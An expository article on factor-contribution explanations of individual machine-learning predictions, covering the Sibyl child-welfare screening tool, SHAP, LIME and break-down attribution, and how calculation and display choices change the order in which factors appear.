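# Factor-contribution explanations of individual predictions, and how the order of the factors affects decisions

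## What a factor-contribution explanation is, and why its order came into question

A factor-contribution explanation breaks down one prediction by a machine-learning model into the amount by which each input raised or lowered it. The inputs, such as a person's age or the number of late payments on a loan, are the factors. (Machine-learning papers usually call them "features".) The amount for each factor is its contribution, which is positive if the factor raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Contributions are measured from a baseline, often the model's average prediction over many cases. This kind of explanation is local because it covers a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general.

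People who have to act on a prediction usually see the contributions as a list or a bar chart, and its designer must choose which factors to put first. These can be the factors that raised the prediction, the factors that lowered it, or those with the largest contributions in either direction. In 2021 the designers of a tool for child-welfare staff suggested that this choice might change people's decisions, but they had not tested the idea.

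### The Sibyl tool

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe how they developed the tool of the same name over a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. In the United States, teachers and other members of the public report suspected child abuse to regional child protective services agencies. Specialists called screeners either screen a referral in, which starts an investigation, or screen it out, which means the agency records it without investigating. Agencies received 4.3 million referrals in 2018 and screened in 56% of them. Investigators found abuse or neglect in only 16.8% of those cases. A mistaken decision can leave a child in danger if the referral is screened out, or cause a family lasting distress if it is screened in.

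In this county a supervisor screens in the most urgent referrals immediately. The others go to a team, which spends five to ten minutes on each referral and decides after one or two minutes of discussion. The screeners spend much of that time identifying what they call risk factors (such as a parent's criminal record) and protective factors (such as a trusted adult in the child's life) and weighing them against each other. So they were already used to two-sided lists before any software produced one.

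The county was introducing a LASSO model with 461 features. LASSO is a form of linear regression in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the features and fitting sets many of the weights to zero. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. The team sees this estimate as a risk score from 1 to 20, where 20 is the highest.

The score alone was of limited use to them. In a simulated session, three teams each reviewed seven to nine past referrals with the score beside the usual information. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and added, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

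Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays to accompany the score. One was a table of contributions. Another let the screener change a factor and see how the score changed, and a third showed similar past cases. The other two described the model in general, one showing the overall importance of each factor and the other showing the spread of factor values at each score. In interviews, the screeners were most interested in the table of contributions, and it became the page that opens first.

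Each row of the table has a short description of a factor, its value for this child, and a bar. A red bar pointing right means the factor raised the risk score, a blue bar pointing left means it lowered the score, and the bar's length shows the size of the contribution. Zytek and colleagues calculated the contributions with SHAP, an algorithm derived from game theory. In their example, the child's very young age raises the score, while having two past referrals lowers it, because the average child in the data has more than two.

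The referrals show why the baseline matters to a reader. Two earlier reports of abuse sound like bad news, yet the bar is blue. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), an article for MIT's news office, describes a similar case with three referrals and reports Zytek's worry that a screener who sees such a bar may stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

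The words "positive" and "negative" also caused difficulty. To a data scientist, a positive contribution increases the prediction, but a screener would hardly call an increase in risk positive. The designers therefore replaced these words in the tool and its instructions with the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". They also added a switch to a side-by-side view, with a separate table for each type of factor, because the screeners said they normally listed factors that way. In the single table, the reader can sort contributions in ascending order, with the most negative first, or in descending order, with the most positive first. The side-by-side view has no single top row, so neither sign comes first in the same way, though the factors within each table are still ordered.

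### The two user studies

Zytek and colleagues first evaluated Sibyl with 12 data scientists and social scientists who had never screened a referral, partly to find faults in the interface before the experts used it. They then evaluated it with 13 of the county's screeners. Participants watched a short video about the tool and worked through seven cases. Each case included a real referral narrative with the names changed, a risk score, and Sibyl's pages filled with synthetic data to protect the families' privacy. Participants decided whether to screen the case in or out, rated their confidence and their trust in the score, and marked which explanations had helped. The non-experts completed 75 case analyses and the screeners completed 73.

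| Display | Non-experts: helpful in | Screeners: helpful in |
|---|---|---|
| Table of contributions | 90.7% of analyses | 91.8% of analyses |
| Changing a factor to see the new score | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Spread of factor values at each score | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Overall importance of each factor | 0% | 0% |

The contribution table's lead is very large, though some of it may be because the table was the opening page. Zytek and colleagues suspect that screeners, who are used to deciding quickly, had no time to explore more than one display.

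The percentages also reflect opinion: they measure how often people found the table helpful, but don't show whether it improved any decisions. The synthetic data had no real outcomes against which to check screening decisions, and no group in these studies worked without the table for comparison. Zytek and colleagues state that they did not measure how effective the decisions were.

The same limit applies to participants' reports of their reliance on the model. Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Non-experts reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, and screeners in 15.6%. Nobody compared these reports with how closely the decisions followed the score.

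Some of the free comments suggest how people read the table. When participants were asked what had made them trust the model more or less, five answers concerned the number of factors on the list, including "Very few risk factors" and "The lack of protective factors". The sort order would not change the totals for readers who count red and blue bars this way, but if readers stopped after the first few rows of a long list, it would determine whether they saw positive or negative contributions.

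During the studies, Sibyl displayed all of the model's more than 400 factors, many with a weight at or near zero, and one participant complained, "Too many factors listed." In response, the designers showed only ten factors by default and added a button to show the rest. They also merged related rows and added up their contributions, because factors such as "child is less than 1 year old" had appeared separately from the child's age in years, and one age row could have a long bar while another had none. Finally, they replaced "true" and "false" entries with plain statements, so "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings".

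None of these changes concerned the sort order. A year later, *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of the screeners' confusion and distrust to the factors themselves, because of how they were worded or because they seemed irrelevant. Screeners did not see, for example, what a family's food aid had to do with the risk to a child.

### The conjecture of 2021

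Section 7.5, near the end of the Sibyl paper, gives a short list of cognitive biases that explanations might encourage. Displays of similar past cases may lead people to decide by resemblance, and what-if displays may lead them to see causes where the model has only correlations. Another item concerns the order of factor contributions. Zytek and colleagues suggest that listing contributions in ascending order, with the negative ones first, "may result in different decisions" than listing them in descending order, with the positive ones first. They propose that the cause is availability bias, which they describe as putting too much importance on "recent or memorable events or information". They add that further user studies may show how far explanations cause or worsen such biases.

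They do not predict which list would lead to more investigations, and the mechanism is compatible with either result. Consider a child with several strong risk factors and several strong protective ones. In a descending list, the screener reads the risk factors first and ends on the strongest protective factor. This list should produce more screen-ins if screeners give the most weight to what they read first. If they give the most weight to what they read last, the ascending list should produce more, because it ends on the strongest risk factor. The word "recent" fits the end of a list better, but a long red bar in the top row could well be the most memorable thing on the page.

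Neither study could distinguish between these possibilities, because Zytek and colleagues did not assign some participants to an ascending list and others to a descending one.

Availability bias is a loose name for the proposed cause. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982) is about how people judge frequency and probability, which they may do by how easily examples come to mind. Zytek and colleagues take the term from *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which defines it similarly, as the impression that memorable, unusual or adverse events are more frequent than they are. The remedy given there is to show how often the outcome really occurs. Neither account involves position in a list. One could connect the two by supposing that a factor read a moment ago comes to mind more easily than the others, but that assumption needs its own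 evidence.

Psychologists call what the conjecture describes an order effect, which is a change in judgement caused only by the sequence in which the same information appears. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, distinguish two forms: primacy, in which earlier information gets disproportionate weight, and recency, in which later information does.

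Whether to expect primacy or recency depends on the task. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite Hastie and Park, who argued that judgements people form as the information arrives tend towards primacy, and judgements from memory towards recency. Screeners who talk a case over with the table in front of them are probably closer to the first case. But the experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) produced recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and a list of risk and protective factors is inconsistent evidence almost by design. So the general findings do not yield a clear prediction for Sibyl either.

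Soon after the paper appeared, Zewe reported that the team planned a quantitative study of how the tool affects decisions in real cases. By 2023 the team had changed its approach to evaluation. In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that formal user studies cannot capture the complexity of real decisions and take too much of the users' time. They propose tracking an organisation's own performance figures after deployment instead. Their version of Sibyl for wind-turbine engineers lets readers choose how to sort the factors: by size regardless of sign, in ascending order, in descending order, or side by side. This is convenient for the engineers, but it does not tell a designer which order to set as the default, which readers will see unless they change it.

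### Factors, explanations and cases

Experiments on order in explanations have rearranged quite different things, so a result for one of these things may not hold for another.

The conjecture is about the order of factors within one explanation, when the prediction, the factors and their contributions stay the same. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) reports an experiment that comes fairly close to testing this. It rearranged the six sentences of an explanation for a recommendation, without changing their wording, for 122 participants. The order affected how well people understood the explanation but had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation. However, the sentences covered matters such as price and availability, and had no signed amounts to sort them by.

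A designer can also choose the order of several explanations of one case. Sibyl, for example, opens on the contribution table and leaves the other displays a click away. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that in medical diagnosis, the doctor should see the contributions of the patient's measurements before the model's diagnosis, so as not to start from a conclusion and look for support. This advice is about when the doctor sees the list, so it applies whether the factors are in ascending or descending order.

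Finally, the order of successive cases may matter, because a person who sees a model make most of its mistakes early may trust it less than one who sees the same mistakes late. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people who checked where an image classifier had supposedly located faces in blurred photographs, and found only small effects. Their study varied people's experience of the model over many predictions, whereas sorting a list of factors might change how much weight a person gives one piece of evidence in a single decision. The remedies also differ, since shuffling the cases would not change the order of the factors within each explanation.

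Some researchers expect the order of factors to change decisions, mainly because order effects are common in other kinds of judgement. Others expect it to have little effect, because the effects have been small when people work with AI explanations. Still others think the wording of the factors, their number and the form of the display matter more.

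## How the contributions are calculated

In a linear model, a factor's contribution follows directly from the model's formula. In most other models, it also depends on choices in the calculation, which can change which factors are at the top of the list.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each factor by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results to a constant to make its prediction. The simplest definition of a factor's contribution is its coefficient times its value, but this depends on where the factor's scale starts. If a model adds 2 points for each year of age, a 30-year-old gets 60 points for age. If the model instead uses years since the eighteenth birthday, the same person gets only 24, although the two versions make identical predictions.

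Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, avoid this problem by measuring each value from its average:

contribution = coefficient × (this person's value − the average value)

If the average age is 40, the 30-year-old's contribution is 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 on either scale. The baseline is the prediction for someone with the average value of every factor. The baseline plus all the contributions equals the prediction, a property called additivity.

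The formula explains the blue bar that could confuse Sibyl's screeners. The child had fewer past referrals than average, so the difference from the average is negative, which makes the contribution negative too.

In a linear model, a factor's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the other factors. Many other models contain interactions, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

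### The Shapley formula

Suppose a reference applicant has a credit-risk score of 30, where a higher score means a higher risk. Late payments add 20 points, high debt adds 10, and having both adds a further 12. Long employment subtracts 18. An applicant with all three factors therefore scores 30 + 20 + 10 + 12 − 18 = 54.

The 12 extra points belong to late payments and debt jointly, so a list with one number per factor has to divide them somehow. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. This rule, the Shapley value, treats the factors as the players:

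φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- φᵢ is the contribution of factor i.
- n is the total number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that does not include i, and s is the number of factors in it. S may be empty.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every possible S.
- v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others are at the reference.
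- v(S ∪ {i}) is the prediction when factor i has the applicant's value as well.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

The second bracket is the change in the prediction when factor i is added to the factors in S, and the first bracket is the weight of that change. The reference applicant can be turned into the real one by entering one factor at a time, in any of n! orders. In s! (n − s − 1)! of these orders, the factors in S, and no others, come before i. The weight is the share of such orders, so the formula gives the average change from entering i over all n! orders.

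For late payments, there are four possible sets:

| Factors already entered | Score before | Score after adding late payments | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | +20 | 1/3 |
| High debt | 40 | 72 | +32 | 1/6 |
| Long employment | 12 | 32 | +20 | 1/6 |
| High debt and long employment | 22 | 54 | +32 | 1/3 |

The changes of +20 and +32 each have a total weight of one half, so the contribution of late payments is (20 + 32) / 2 = +26. High debt adds 10 if it enters before late payments and 22 if it enters after them, so its contribution is (10 + 22) / 2 = +16. Long employment subtracts 18 in every order, so its contribution is −18. Adding the three contributions to 30 gives 30 + 26 + 16 − 18 = 54. Late payments and high debt each receive half of the 12 shared points.

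Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. The first is additivity, which they call local accuracy. The second is missingness, which means that a factor absent from the input gets a contribution of zero. The third is consistency, which means that a factor's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the factor has a larger effect. They show that the Shapley value is the only additive explanation with all three. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the only earlier method for explaining single predictions of tree models had the first two properties but not consistency.

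The formula gives equal weight to every order of entry. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* that some orders may make no sense if one factor is known to precede another. Their method leaves out the impossible orders and can give the remaining ones unequal weights. In the credit example, someone who believed that high debt leads to late payments might allow only the orders in which debt comes first. With equal weights for those orders, debt would contribute +10 and late payments +32.

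### How SHAP estimates the contributions

The credit example gives the score for every combination of factors. A real model usually needs a value for every input, so the software can't leave one out. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average prediction given the known values in S. In practice, the software keeps the applicant's values for the factors in S, fills in the others from a sample of other people's records, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. When none of the applicant's values are kept, this average is the baseline.

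Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. With n factors, calculating each contribution requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, or four for three factors and more than 500 million for 30. One solution is to average the changes over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, gets the contributions from a regression. It switches combinations of factors on and off, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear formula to them. It weights the combinations so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when every combination is included. The formula must also match the baseline when every factor is off and the actual prediction when every factor is on.

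Shapley values are easier to calculate for some models. In a linear model with statistically independent factors, a factor's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the factor's value and its average. For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also fits a linear formula, but with a different aim. It creates many altered copies of the case, obtains the model's prediction for each one, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, with a penalty for complexity that keeps the number of factors small. The coefficients of this local model are the explanation.

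LIME's coefficients describe how the model behaves near this case, and they need not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The local model only approximates the original model, so its output can differ from the actual prediction even for the case it explains. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME would produce Shapley values if it used their weights and no complexity penalty. With its usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, it can violate additivity, consistency or both.

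LIME's results also depend on which altered copies it samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Running LIME twice on the same case may therefore give somewhat different coefficients, and two factors with similar coefficients could switch order.

### Break-down attribution

The Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders of the factors, while break-down attribution, which Staniak and Biecek proposed, uses only one order. It starts from the average prediction and sets the factors to the applicant's values one after another. Each factor's contribution is the change in the average prediction when that factor is set. The starting average and the contributions always add up to the applicant's prediction, but when factors interact, the sizes of the contributions depend on the order.

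In the credit example, entering late payments first raises the score from 30 to 50, and entering debt next raises it to 72. Late payments therefore get +20 and debt gets +22, which includes all 12 shared points because debt enters second. If debt enters first, it gets +10 and late payments get +32. Long employment gets −18 in either order.

| Method | Late payments | High debt | Long employment |
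|---|---|---|---|
| Break-down, late payments first | +20 | +22 | −18 |
| Break-down, debt first | +32 | +10 | −18 |
| Shapley value | +26 | +16 | −18 |

All three rows describe the same applicant, model and score. In magnitude order, which sorts factors by the size of their contribution regardless of sign, debt comes first in the first row and last in the other two. The order of calculation has changed which factor ranks first, separately from any choice about how to display the factors.

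A designer who uses break-down attribution therefore needs a rule for the order in which factors enter. Staniak and Biecek choose the order step by step. In their step-up version, they start from the average prediction and look for the factor that moves it furthest. In their step-down version, they start from the actual prediction and release the factors one by one, each time choosing the one whose release keeps the average closest to that prediction. They say these explanations are easier to interpret than Shapley values.

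A rule that picks a sensible order of entry can still produce a poor ranking. In the credit example, the step-down version releases long employment first, then debt, then late payments, which gives debt +22 and late payments +20. Debt becomes the largest contribution, although late payments have twice the effect of debt when each acts alone.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show the same problem in a model trained on data about the passengers of the *Titanic*. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It gives a two-year-old boy travelling in second class a 96.4% chance of survival, and they explained this prediction in four ways:

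| Method | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | +0.81 |
| Break-down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | +0.48 | +0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | +0.24 | +0.41 |
| LIME | +0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The contribution for second class even has a different sign in the two break-down lists. When class enters before age, it lowers the boy's chances by 6.6 percentage points, because most people in second class were adults. When it enters after age, it raises them by 48 points, because the boy is now being compared with other children, most of whom travelled in third class. Both lists are reasonable descriptions of the model's behaviour, but two readers who each saw a different one would draw opposite conclusions about ticket class.

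In the table, the SHAP and break-down rows each add up to about 0.56, the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for the boy. LIME's figures add up to 0.22, so they need to be interpreted differently.

Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the Shapley value is the average of the break-down contributions over all possible orders. Averaging makes the result independent of any one order but hides how much the contributions vary between orders. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore propose calculating break-down contributions for many random orders and displaying their spread around the average. In the credit example, a reader would see that the contribution of late payments averages +26 but ranges from +20 to +32 depending on the order.

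They also propose a method called iBreakDown, which can give two interacting factors a joint contribution. For the boy on the *Titanic*, age and class together get +53.5 points. To find out how often interactions occur, they produced 5,600 explanations, using 28 data sets, four models for each and 50 cases per model. They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to only about 36%, so interactions are common but probably less so than they report. The share was highest for random forests, at about half. Even models with no interactions sometimes appeared to have them, which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute to correlations in the data.

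### How the baseline and the background data affect the ranking

Interactions are only one reason why a factor's rank may change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the available methods and conclude that every one depends on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

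One of these assumptions is the baseline. Suppose a linear model adds 4 points for each late payment and half a point for each percentage point of income that goes towards debt. An applicant has five late payments and spends 50% of her income on debt. The average applicant has two late payments and spends 30%. Compared with that average, her late payments contribute +12 and her debt +10. A lender might prefer to compare her with people whose loans it approved, who have one late payment and spend 10% on average. Her late payments then contribute +16 and her debt +20. Both comparisons are legitimate, but each explains a different gap in score, and the largest contribution changes from late payments to debt.

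SHAP's baseline also varies by chance if the software draws the background data at random. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect of this variation. They used four data sets on income, credit and diabetes and several types of model, with 100 background records at a time. They drew the background data five times for the same trained model, and separately retrained the model with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed.

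Their opening example is a loan applicant whom a neural network rejected with high confidence. The first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three largest contributions. A second run on the same model and applicant gave three different factors, namely savings, checking account and credit history. This is only one case, but the broader comparisons also showed substantial changes among the top factors, even for confident predictions. Redrawing the background data generally caused more disagreement on the larger data sets, and retraining caused more on the smaller ones. Hwang and colleagues caution that they couldn't fully control the random choice of factor combinations in Kernel SHAP, so the background data may not account for all the variation between runs.

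Small numerical changes can reorder a list. If two factors contribute +10.1 and +10.0, a change of 0.2 in one of them can swap their places while the explanation as a whole hardly changes. Consistent with this, the study often found more stability when it measured the size of the contributions than when it measured their rank. More background data may improve stability. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stability improved as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 records, although the larger sample required more computation.

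### How the encoding of a factor affects its rank

The way a factor is represented in the data can also change its contribution. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this with census data from Virginia. Their main data set covered 46,144 people, and a gradient-boosting model used eight factors to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They grouped ages into ranges, as analysts often do for ordinary reasons.

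The clearest example divided the ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median age of their range, without changing the model or the SHAP explainer. For one person, the size of age's contribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank dropped from first to fifth.

The reason is similar to the one for the blue bar in Sibyl. An age of 30 may be unusually low in a data set, so it gets a large contribution. If the data set records only that the person is under 50, the value becomes typical and the contribution shrinks.

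A second set of experiments used the ranges in training as well, so each version of the data had its own model. In some cases the rank of age changed by as much as 20 places. This was possible with only eight factors because the software had split each categorical factor, such as occupation, into a separate yes-or-no entry for every category. Where age had been the top factor, it often fell by three to five places. Since these models were retrained, part of the change may reflect a real difference in how they used age, so the experiment with the fixed model is better evidence about the explanation itself.

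Hwang and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this effect. They searched for age ranges that would push age as far down the list as possible, as a lender might do to hide its reliance on age from an auditor. In at least 88% of cases, the contributions still added up to the outcome the model had originally predicted, so checking the totals would not have revealed the manipulation.

Splitting one factor into several entries divides a large contribution into smaller ones that may each rank low. Merging the entries, as Sibyl's designers did with their overlapping age rows, can move the factor back up the list.

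### How correlated factors exchange places

Correlated factors carry much of the same information, so it is difficult to say how much each one contributed. Part of the difficulty is how to define v(S). If the software fills in missing values without considering the known ones, it may create unrealistic people, such as someone with a large mortgage and no debt. If it uses only values that fit the known ones, a factor the model never uses can receive a contribution just because it is correlated with one the model does use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general only when the factors are independent.

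Training the model adds another source of variation. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When two factors are almost interchangeable, a tiny numerical difference may determine which one the first tree uses. This changes the remaining errors and makes later trees slightly more likely to use the same factor. Over many trees, most of the importance may go to the factor that was used first, although the predictions would be nearly the same either way.

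The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 5,000 records and 50 factors in ten groups of five. By design, the factors within each group were correlated and had equal effects on the outcome. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.95, repeated the experiment 50 times at each level, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the repetitions.

The researchers compared the best of 30 tuned models, one very large model with about 15,000 trees, and two methods that average SHAP values over independently trained models. The simpler method changes only the random seed. The other, DASH, which the researchers developed, also varies the training settings and selects models that rely on different factors. They then applied the methods to real data, including a breast cancer data set with 30 factors, in which 21 pairs had a correlation above 0.9.

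| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Stability, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | not reported |
| Average over random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The artificial data support the proposed mechanism, but the effect there is small. The very large model was already the least stable at zero correlation, so first-mover bias can't explain all of its disadvantage. A more direct test kept the correlation within groups at 0.9 and varied the number of trees. Importance became steadily more concentrated as a single model grew, but not when the researchers spread the same number of trees over independent models.

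The effect is much larger on the breast cancer data set. Its measurements include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so the model can use any of several nearly equivalent factors. The problem is less severe on a housing data set with weaker correlations, where the best single model scored 0.969 and DASH scored 0.978, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These figures describe global rankings, which Caraker and colleagues obtained by averaging the size of each factor's SHAP values over many cases, so they do not show how often one person's list would change. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* comes closer to measuring this, because its experiments with retrained models compared explanations of the same case.

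*The Attribution Impossibility*, a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), argues that better software can't remove the problem completely. The paper calls a ranking faithful if it matches the importance of the factors in the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it places every factor above or below every other. If two equally good models rank a pair of correlated factors in opposite ways, any single ranking that puts one factor above the other will be wrong for one of the models, so no ranking can have all three properties.

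They illustrate this with a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is retrained repeatedly on the same data, SHAP might rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed unstable rankings of this kind. The survey again measured global importance, so the share could differ for individual explanations.

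One proposed solution is to average over many models and report a tie when two factors are effectively interchangeable. With 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of comparisons are estimated to reverse. However, a list of single factors can't naturally show a tie, because one of the two must still appear above the other.

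## Choosing which factors appear and in what order

Once the software has calculated the contributions, a designer has to decide how to sort them and how many to show. A model may use hundreds of factors, so most displays show only a few, and the sorting rule can determine which ones the reader sees. The credit applicant from the previous section is a simple test case, with a baseline of 30, a score of 54, and contributions of +26 from late payments, +16 from high debt and −18 from long employment.

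### Descending and ascending order

Descending order puts late payments first, then high debt, then long employment. The factors that raised the score are together at the top, which suits a reader who wants to know why the score is high. The factors that hardly mattered are in the middle, between the positive and negative ones. In a list as long as Sibyl's first version, which had more than 400 factors, a reader would have had to scroll past many nearly empty rows to get from the longest red bar to the longest blue one.

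Ascending order reverses the list to long employment, high debt, and late payments. The strongest reason for a lower score comes first, but the factors that raised the score run from weakest to strongest. A reader who stops at the first red bar sees high debt but not late payments, the largest contribution.

The sort order that lists unfavorable factors first depends on what the model predicts. Late payments contribute positively to a risk score but negatively to a credit score, where higher is better, so sorting by contribution puts them at opposite ends of the two lists.

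### Magnitude order

Ordering factors by magnitude puts late payments (+26) first, followed by long employment (−18) and high debt (+16). Readers can quickly see which factors moved the prediction most. But red and blue bars alternate, so readers who want to weigh the reasons for a high score against the reasons for a low one have to sort them. This order can also hide many small contributions in the same direction. Ten factors that each added 3 points would together add more than late payments, but all ten would rank below high debt.

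Correlated factors can swap places, as the previous section described. The SHAP library, the software most closely associated with the method, has an option that keeps such factors together in its bar chart. According to the guide to SHAP's *bar plot*, the library trains small models on pairs of factors to measure how far one can replace the other, then places largely interchangeable factors next to each other. In the guide's example, which predicts income from census data, the only such pair is marital status and relationship. The library still sorts factors by importance as far as this grouping allows, but a weak factor can rise because its partner is strong.

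### Separate columns by sign

A two-column display would list late payments and high debt on one side and long employment on the other. Sibyl's side-by-side view does this, so the strongest positive and strongest negative factors both appear at the top.

Comparing sizes across the columns is harder, especially if each column has its own scale. Giving each column the same number of rows can also make the evidence look more balanced than it is. With three rows per column, an applicant with nine factors that raised the score and three that lowered it will appear to have three of each. One column also has to be on the left, where someone reading English will probably start.

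### An order taken from the reader's own work

A designer can also use an order that the reader already knows, such as the order of questions on a loan application. If the form covers debt, then employment, then payment history, every applicant's list begins with debt, whatever its contribution. Experienced readers know where to look for each factor and can easily compare two applicants. Sorting each case by its own contributions makes this comparison harder, because the same factor may be in row 1 for one person and row 8 for the next. SHAP's guide to decision plots, which draw the running total as a line, therefore has a section on keeping the same order and scale across several plots.

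With a fixed order, the reader has to look for the long bars to find the largest contributions. A fixed order also needs a separate rule for shortening the list. For example, in shapviz, an R library, a designer can turn off sorting in the charts of overall importance. The charts then show the first factors in the data, which may not be the most important.

### An order the reader can change

Sibyl's readers can switch between ascending and descending order. They can also search for a factor by name or filter by category, such as demographics or referral history, but Zytek and colleagues enabled searching and filtering only in the full list. Re-sorting lets readers see the factors at either end of the list first, but two people discussing the same referral may be looking at different rows.

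Which factors appear also depends on whether the software selects them before or after sorting. If it selects the ten largest contributions and then sorts them, the ascending and descending lists contain the same ten factors. If it sorts all the factors and keeps the first ten rows, the two lists may have no factor in common.

### What a short list leaves out

The credit example shows the effect of sorting first and cutting afterwards. If there is room for only two factors, each rule gives a different account of the applicant:

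| Rule | First factor shown | Second factor shown | Factor left out | Baseline plus the two shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | Late payments, +26 | High debt, +16 | Long employment, −18 | 72 |
| Ascending | Long employment, −18 | High debt, +16 | Late payments, +26 | 28 |
| Magnitude | Late payments, +26 | Long employment, −18 | High debt, +16 | 38 |
| Order of the form | High debt, +16 | Long employment, −18 | Late payments, +26 | 28 |

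The descending list gives two reasons for high risk and none against it, while the magnitude list gives one of each. Two columns with one row each would contain the same factors as the magnitude list. If a loan officer decided differently with the descending and magnitude lists, the cause could be the order or the missing information about employment.

None of the shortened lists adds up to the actual score of 54. A display can restore the total with a final row that combines all the remaining factors, but contributions of opposite sign cancel out in that row. If the hidden factors contributed +9 and −8, the row would show +1, which looks negligible even though each factor had a noticeable effect. Hidden contributions with the same sign add up, so the final row may have the longest bar in the chart with no factor's name beside it.

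### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

A bar chart, like Sibyl's table, gives each factor a row, with bars that point right or left from the same zero line. Reordering the factors moves the bars up or down without changing their length or direction. The chart is easy to read, but the bars alone do not show how the contributions lead from the baseline to the prediction.

A waterfall plot does show this, because each bar starts where the previous one ended. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, point out that this emphasises additivity but also implies that the contributions apply in a specific order. In a waterfall with the contributions in descending order from top to bottom, the credit score goes from 30 to 56, then 72, then 54. In ascending order, it goes from 30 to 12, then 28, then 54. If the lender rejects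 applicants above 60, the score temporarily exceeds the threshold in the first chart but not in the second.

SHAP draws its waterfalls the other way up. According to the guide to SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts from the baseline at the bottom and reaches the prediction at the top. A reader who starts with the top row therefore sees the last step first. This also reverses the path for a given order of rows:

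| Order of rows, from the top | Running total if the chart starts at the top | Running total if the chart starts at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 30, 56, 72, 54 | 30, 12, 28, 54 |
| Ascending | 30, 12, 28, 54 | 30, 56, 72, 54 |
| Magnitude | 30, 56, 38, 54 | 30, 46, 28, 54 |

Collaris and colleagues suspected that reading upwards might be counterintuitive, and drew a version that runs downwards for the second of their two experiments.

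The intermediate totals in a SHAP waterfall generally aren't predictions, although they look like them. The first total in the descending chart is 56, but the model gives 50 to an applicant who differs from the reference only in late payments. The totals differ because SHAP assigns late payments half of the 12 points that they share with debt. In a break-down waterfall, each total is the model's average prediction at that stage, but this would no longer hold if the rows were re-sorted without recalculating the contributions.

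A force plot places all the contributions along one horizontal line, in two blocks that meet at the prediction. The factors that raised the prediction are in a red block on the left, pushing right, and those that lowered it are in a blue block on the right, pushing left. The code in shapiq, a library that adapted SHAP's charts, places the largest positive and largest negative contributions next to the prediction.

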